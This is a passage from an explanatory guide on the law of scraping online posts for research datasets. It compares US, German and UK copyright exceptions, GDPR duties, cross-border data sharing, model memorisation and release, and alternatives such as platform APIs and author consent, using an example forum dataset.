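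Web archives fill only some of the gaps. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* checked 1,000 dead image links and found that the Wayback Machine had records for only 21.3% of them. Archives may do better with news articles and government pages. Archived copies of private people's deleted posts also defeat the purpose of deletion, and linking to one may require the author's permission.

Released features are the easiest remedy to provide, but other researchers can use them to answer only the questions that the first team thought of. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, removed all text, profiles and links from its released data and replaced each identifier with a scrambled code. Other researchers can reproduce every figure in the paper from what is left, but they cannot test whether the misleading tweets were angrier than the accurate ones.

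A later team can also use features to check how far its rehydrated data have drifted. Kim had published a table of word counts for 5,000 of the violent tweets. Küpfer compared it with the tweets he could still download and showed that their wording had changed.

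## How would a US and European team clear one project, step by step?

The example team could probably complete all six steps lawfully if it published links and labels and kept the 100,000 posts on closed servers. The US university would rely on fair use, and the German one on the Article 3 exception. This example is not legal advice, and a real team should have a lawyer review its plan before scraping.

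The table covers the case where nobody on the team has accepted the forum's terms and the scraper fetches only pages anyone can open, at a modest speed.

| Step | US university: rule and main risk | German university: rule and main risk | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Fair use. The forum might bring a contract claim. | Article 3 exception. Getting past a barrier would end lawful access. | Dated copies of the terms and robots.txt, the scraper's log and a memo on fair use |
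| Storage | Fair use. A leak would give readers free copies. | Article 3 exception, with appropriate security. A leak could also breach the GDPR. | Where each copy is, who can open it and when the team will review it |
| Cleaning | Fair use. Pasted newspaper articles carry the largest damages. | Article 3 exception. The team might keep personal details it doesn't need. | The cleaning script and a count of what it removed |
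| Annotation | Fair use. An annotation firm might keep or reuse the posts. | Article 3 exception. The firm might mishandle personal data. | The instructions to annotators and the firm's contract |
| Training | Fair use. The model might memorise posts. | Article 3 exception. A model that memorises posts may contain personal data. | The version of the data, the type of model and any memorisation tests |
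| Release of links and labels | Plain links copy nothing. Some may lead to pasted articles. | Links to an open forum need no permission. Labels beside them can reveal personal information. | What the team released and why, with an address for removal requests |

Most of these records take a few minutes to make but are very hard to recreate. If the forum changes its terms next year, for example, the team will need a dated copy to prove what they were on the day of the scrape.

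### Which country's law applies to each copy?

Whether a copy infringes copyright normally depends on the law of the country where it is made. *Legal Literacies for Text Data Mining*, a case study from the LLTDM-X project led by the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the consequences with an invented European country called Floria. Two US researchers want to analyse Florian Facebook posts and newspaper articles about the 2020 US presidential election, first by themselves and then with a colleague at Floria University.

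As long as the two Americans do all the copying in the United States, US courts would apply fair use to it, even though Florians wrote the posts. Florian law governs any downloading their Florian colleague does at home.

Pooling the data is harder because the law in both countries must permit the sharing. Floria's national exception covers only private use, so the colleague may mine her posts but may not send them to the Americans. Fair use may allow the Americans to send her their posts, but she would still need a Florian legal ground for whatever she did with them. LLTDM-X also warns the Americans against encouraging her to break Florian law, since a US court might treat that as inducing infringement.

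These differences could influence which countries researchers study. LLTDM-X cites a survey that found only about a fifth of countries had research exceptions broad enough to cover the full range of text and data mining. An American researcher who wants to share data may choose a German partner over a Florian one, so questions about Floria would get less attention.

The simplest arrangement for copyright is for each university to scrape its own copy, starting on the same day. The teams can then compare hashes to find posts that changed between the two downloads. Scraping twice doubles the load on the forum, but that is unlikely to matter for 100,000 pages spread over several days. Alternatively, the German half of the team could give its US colleagues access to its copy, because Germany allows sharing within a defined research group.

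A team that publishes full posts by uploading them in California can't safely assume that German law doesn't apply. LLTDM-X's guidance does apply the law of the place where the team uploads the data, even if people can read it all over the world. But it also cites a German lawsuit against Project Gutenberg, a US library of free ebooks. In 2018 a Frankfurt court ruled against the library over 18 books that were out of copyright in the United States but not in Germany, because German readers could download them.

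A German court's judgment against the US university would still be difficult to enforce. The poster would have to ask a US court to recognise it, and California courts can refuse if a judgment is repugnant to public policy, which is a demanding test. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022), the Ninth Circuit allowed enforcement of a French copyright judgment after deciding that the use was not fair use anyway. It did not decide whether the judgment could have been enforced if the use had been fair. These obstacles don't protect the German university, which the poster can sue in Germany.

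Contracts follow different rules because their terms usually name the governing law and the courts that hear disputes. Licences can also differ within a team. If two US universities subscribe to different newspaper databases, each researcher may be allowed to mine only her own university's articles, and the team may have to renegotiate the licences before combining the articles.

### Could a British university join?

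A British university could join, but it might be unable to share the posts it copies with the other two. Section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, if the sole purpose is noncommercial research. The researcher doesn't need a university job, but she must acknowledge the source unless this is impossible. The forum's terms can't prevent copying that the section allows.

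Under the section, transferring a copy to "any other person" without the copyright owner's permission is infringement. LLTDM-X groups England with Germany as places where researchers can share a collection within their team, but for England that is hard to reconcile with the section's wording. The British partner would be safer scraping its own copy and exchanging only labels, code and results.

Keeping the posts afterwards is also less certain to be lawful than in Germany. LSE's *Text and data mining (TDM) guidance* says that the exception covers only the period of analysis, and that researchers who can't lawfully keep the data should document their sources and methods so others can repeat the work. Section 29A doesn't set a time limit, and a researcher could argue that checking a result is part of the same research. But unlike Article 3, Section 29A doesn't mention verification, so she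 would have to rely on that argument instead of a rule like the one her German colleague has.

In *The Law of Data Scraping*, Burrow (2021) criticises the British government for dealing only with copyright. The copyright exception in Section 29A leaves database rights, contracts and data protection in place. The British partner therefore has no equivalent of Article 3's permission to extract a substantial part of a protected database, and should check whether the forum's owner holds a database right in the UK.

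In a consultation that ended in February 2025, the British government preferred a much wider exception that would let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. It abandoned that preference in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls the report "a pause and reset", and another firm, Osborne Clarke (2026), stresses that every option remains open. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for culture, wrote to a minister that the government had yet to set out what it would do, and asked which minister was in charge. Section 29A remains the rule for now, and British startups still have no equivalent of the Article 4 exception.

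### What happens if one fact changes?

Suppose a company pays for the research and sees the results three months early. The German university keeps the Article 3 exception unless the company also has decisive influence over it. The British university could lose section 29A much more easily, which the University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* guidance interprets as excluding any "directly or indirectly profit-making purpose". In the US, fair use becomes harder to argue if the classifier is meant for the sponsor's product. In any case, the universities should not give the sponsor the posts, because a company that receives copies needs its own legal ground. Giving everyone the results on the same day would remove one source of doubt, but a project with a commercial purpose would still be commercial.

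Putting the posts behind a login would change the plan more. A US researcher who registers agrees to the ban on scraping, and one who gets around the login risks breaking circumvention and unauthorised-access laws. A German researcher with a genuine account probably has lawful access, and the forum can't enforce a ban on mining that Article 3 permits. But members who post behind a login have not clearly made their words public, so data protection rules become stricter. Utrecht University's *Social media research* guidance suggests contacting the group's administrator or asking members for consent. Both universities should do one or the other before collecting anything. Links would also become less useful, because only members could rehydrate the dataset.

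The example forum's terms forbid scraping. Without that ban, the German university's position would hardly change, but the US university would lose its biggest contractual worry. An American team choosing between two similar forums should therefore give more weight to their terms than a German team needs to. Even if the ban binds the American team, the consequences may be modest. Brown and colleagues point out that where scraping has caused no harm, a platform can often obtain only an order against further scraping.

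If the team releases a generative model trained on the posts, the answer becomes uncertain in all three countries. In the US, the concern is that the model might repeat posts or compete with the people who wrote them. Schneider and colleagues note that smaller models trained on less data may be more likely to reproduce their training data, which is a particular concern for universities because they rarely train large models. In Germany, Article 3 may cover the training, but it doesn't permit the university to make available any posts that the weights contain.

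The UK courts are still considering when a model itself can infringe copyright. In 2025 the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, because the model didn't store them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the November 2026 Court of Appeal hearing of Getty's appeal against that ruling. All three universities could avoid the problem for now by publishing their training code and results without the model weights.

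Publishing the full text would change the German answer from "probably yes" to "no", unless the posters or someone they had authorised gave permission. Section 29A wouldn't allow it either. The US university could argue fair use, but less confidently than for private copying. Having the American partner publish the German copies wouldn't solve the problem for the Germans, because Germany permits sharing those copies only for the joint research.

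### What does data protection law still require?

The German university has to comply with the GDPR even if every poster gives up copyright claims. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) shows what this involves for a project of the same size. In its example, a doctoral student at a European university collects 100,000 posts from three political forums on Reddit and trains a small language model to classify each one as left, centre or right. The title stands for the stages of the work, which are privacy by design, extract, transform, load and present.

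The student starts with a data protection impact assessment, a written account of what she will do with the data, why she needs it and how it could hurt people. European regulators have listed nine warning signs and usually expect an assessment when a project has at least two. Hers has several, including large scale, sensitive data and new technology. She updates the document whenever the plan changes.

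She also needs a legal basis. A public university can usually rely on its task of carrying out research in the public interest, while a private institute would normally have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh the effect on the posters. Political opinions, like health and religion, are specially protected, so the student must also meet the conditions for using such data in research. The parking dataset could contain protected data too, because someone will surely mention a disability when explaining why they need the nearest space. Oh and colleagues point out that data also counts as protected if people can infer a protected characteristic from it.

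Writing to tens of thousands of pseudonymous users would take disproportionate effort, so the student records why she can't do it and puts a public notice on the university's website. Utrecht University suggests also posting a message on the platform itself. That seems the better practice, since Reddit users are more likely to see a message there than on the university's website.

The student encrypts the posts and keeps them on a university server in the EU. Only she and her supervisor can open them. They may keep the data for up to five years, with a review every year. She removes user names, including those quoted inside posts, and replaces each date with its week.

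Even after this, the posts count as personal data because people can search for their wording, so she paraphrases examples in her paper.

If the German half of the example project sends its posts to the US, it needs a legal mechanism for the transfer, often standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission. European regulators also treat remote access from another country as a transfer, so keeping the files on the German server doesn't remove this requirement.

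#### Links can expose the people who wrote the posts

The student replaces each post's identifier with a hash so that nobody can use it to look up the post on Reddit. She should add a secret value before hashing, or somebody could work out the identifiers by guessing. A link-only dataset does the opposite, since it is meant to lead people back to the posts. Oh and colleagues list releasing identifiers as one practical way to share data, but their own student publishes only aggregated statistics.

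The release that carries the least copyright risk can therefore be a poor choice for privacy. In the example dataset, "persuasive: yes" beside a link is information about a person, though it is unlikely to hurt anyone. If the label were "far right" or "depressed", the team would be publishing a searchable list of individuals' supposed politics or illnesses, and some labels would be wrong. A team with such labels should give the table only to researchers who sign an agreement, even though copyright law would let it publish the links.

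The example team also needs a deletion procedure, because users can ask the university to erase its own copy of a post. The GDPR lets a university refuse some requests if erasure would seriously impair the research. Removing one post from 100,000 would rarely do that, so the team should normally agree.

### Where does the guidance disagree?

Utrecht University tells EU researchers that they need not obey terms that prohibit scraping for copyright reasons, but strongly advises them to respect a platform's other terms. Its advice on copyright terms is too broad because it is based on both mining exceptions, and only the one in Article 3 overrides contracts. A researcher at a company therefore couldn't rely on that advice.

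Oh and colleagues state the same rule more precisely, but their student acts more cautiously. Although she has a right to scrape, she registers for Reddit's official API. Reddit allows academic research through the API but forbids researchers to distribute models trained on its data. The student wants to publish her model, so she plans to ask Reddit for permission and to withhold the model if Reddit refuses.

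Registering for official access may have made the model harder to release, because she had to accept the terms that now stand in the way. Article 7 of the directive wouldn't clearly free her from them, because Article 3 covers copying for research and not the distribution of weights. If she had scraped public pages without an account, Reddit would have had a weaker claim that she had agreed to its terms. But collecting the data would have been harder, and Reddit might have blocked her.

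Brown and colleagues, who write for researchers in the United States, accept more risk. They think researchers can almost never eliminate legal risk without damaging the research, and should manage it instead. They also think too much caution would leave academics behind companies that scrape the same sites every day. That is a fair warning, but companies have litigation budgets, and a doctoral student who might be sued personally has good reason to be more careful than OpenAI.

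MIT's white paper describes the university's conflicting interests more than it gives instructions. Schneider and colleagues defend fair use for research but warn that licence terms can effectively eliminate it. They are more pessimistic about contracts than Brown and colleagues, mainly because a library negotiates and signs its licences, while a visitor to an open forum may never have agreed to anything. The MIT paper appeared in July 2026, two months before the Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross*, so its account of that case ends with the trial court.

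The sources also differ on whether the GDPR applies to a US team with no European partner. Oh and colleagues consider it virtually certain for social media research, because global platforms always have EU users. Brown and colleagues say it can apply if the research monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. According to LLTDM-X, most of the practical risk is likely to fall on the companies that supply the data. Brown and colleagues' view is closest to the regulation's text, which doesn't cover foreign researchers merely because a European appears in their data. A one-time sorting of posts about parking might not count as monitoring, but following the same Europeans' posts for a year probably would. The example team can avoid the question by applying the German university's standards to both copies.

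Researchers also need to know whom their advisers represent. Brown and colleagues recommend talking to the ethics board early and often, but warn that a university's lawyers represent the university. A researcher who faces serious personal risk may want her own lawyer, and they mention the Knight First Amendment Institute as a possible source of help. A university's interests can differ from its researchers'. At MIT, for example, researchers depend on fair use, while the university's publishing house, MIT Press, is due a share of the settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay for pirating books.

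Oh and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should count as joint controllers, sharing legal responsibility for the data with their university. They hope this will make researchers think about privacy throughout a project. But it could also make a student liable for compensation that her university is much better able to pay. The case for spreading the liability seems weak, because universities can encourage the same care through training and supervision.

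### Could the team avoid scraping?

#### Openly licensed text

Wikipedia's editors argue on public talk pages, and its licence lets anyone copy and republish what they write. A team that only wants a general classifier for persuasive writing could train it on those arguments and publish the full text. The team would also have a better answer if a court asked, as in *Ross*, why it hadn't used free material. But arguments about whether a town deserves its own article differ from arguments about parking, so the team couldn't learn from them how people argue on the example forum.

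Schneider and colleagues note that Creative Commons licences almost always require credit to the author, which may be impossible in some kinds of training. A team that publishes the text itself can easily credit the authors, but doing so means publishing the user names that a data protection officer would like to remove. An open licence deals with copyright but does not change the team's obligations under the GDPR.

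#### Platform research programmes

Official access solves most of the contract problem, but the team has to accept the platform's limits. Reddit's free API allows 100 requests a minute, so even at one post per request, collecting 100,000 posts would take about 17 hours. According to Oh and colleagues, the API can't retrieve posts more than six months old. The student they describe wants posts from all of 2024, so she would have to start collecting during that year. Reddit also forbids her to redistribute the data, so the next team has to apply for its own access.

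The EU's Digital Services Act offers another route to data from the largest platforms. It covers public data, and researchers at qualifying organisations can also ask a national regulator to approve access to data that isn't public. Brown and colleagues think US researchers might qualify as well if they study systemic risks in the EU. An ordinary discussion forum is too small for these rules and may have no research programme, but the team could ask its owner for permission. Permission would remove the contract risk in the US, and the owner might supply the data as a file, which would avoid 100,000 requests to the server.

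#### Consent from the authors

Of these options, only asking the posters could let the team publish the example forum's own posts in full with the posters' agreement. Each poster could license the copyright in her words and, separately, consent to the use of her personal data. The team would still have to remove other people's writing and private details from her posts.

Volunteers' consent doesn't bind the platform. Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising even though volunteers had agreed to share their data. Consent is also slow to obtain, and the people who give it won't be typical. Oh and colleagues warn that studies based on donated data tend to attract technically confident users.

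Consent would work better for a small part of the dataset. The team could ask the forum's moderators to announce the project, then seek permission for 5,000 randomly chosen posts. If it got permission for 1,000, it could publish those posts in full beside the 100,000 links. Later researchers would have a fixed test set even after links died, at least until an author withdrew. The team could measure how unusual the volunteers were by comparing its classifier's results on their 1,000 posts with its results on the other 4,000, which it would keep private.
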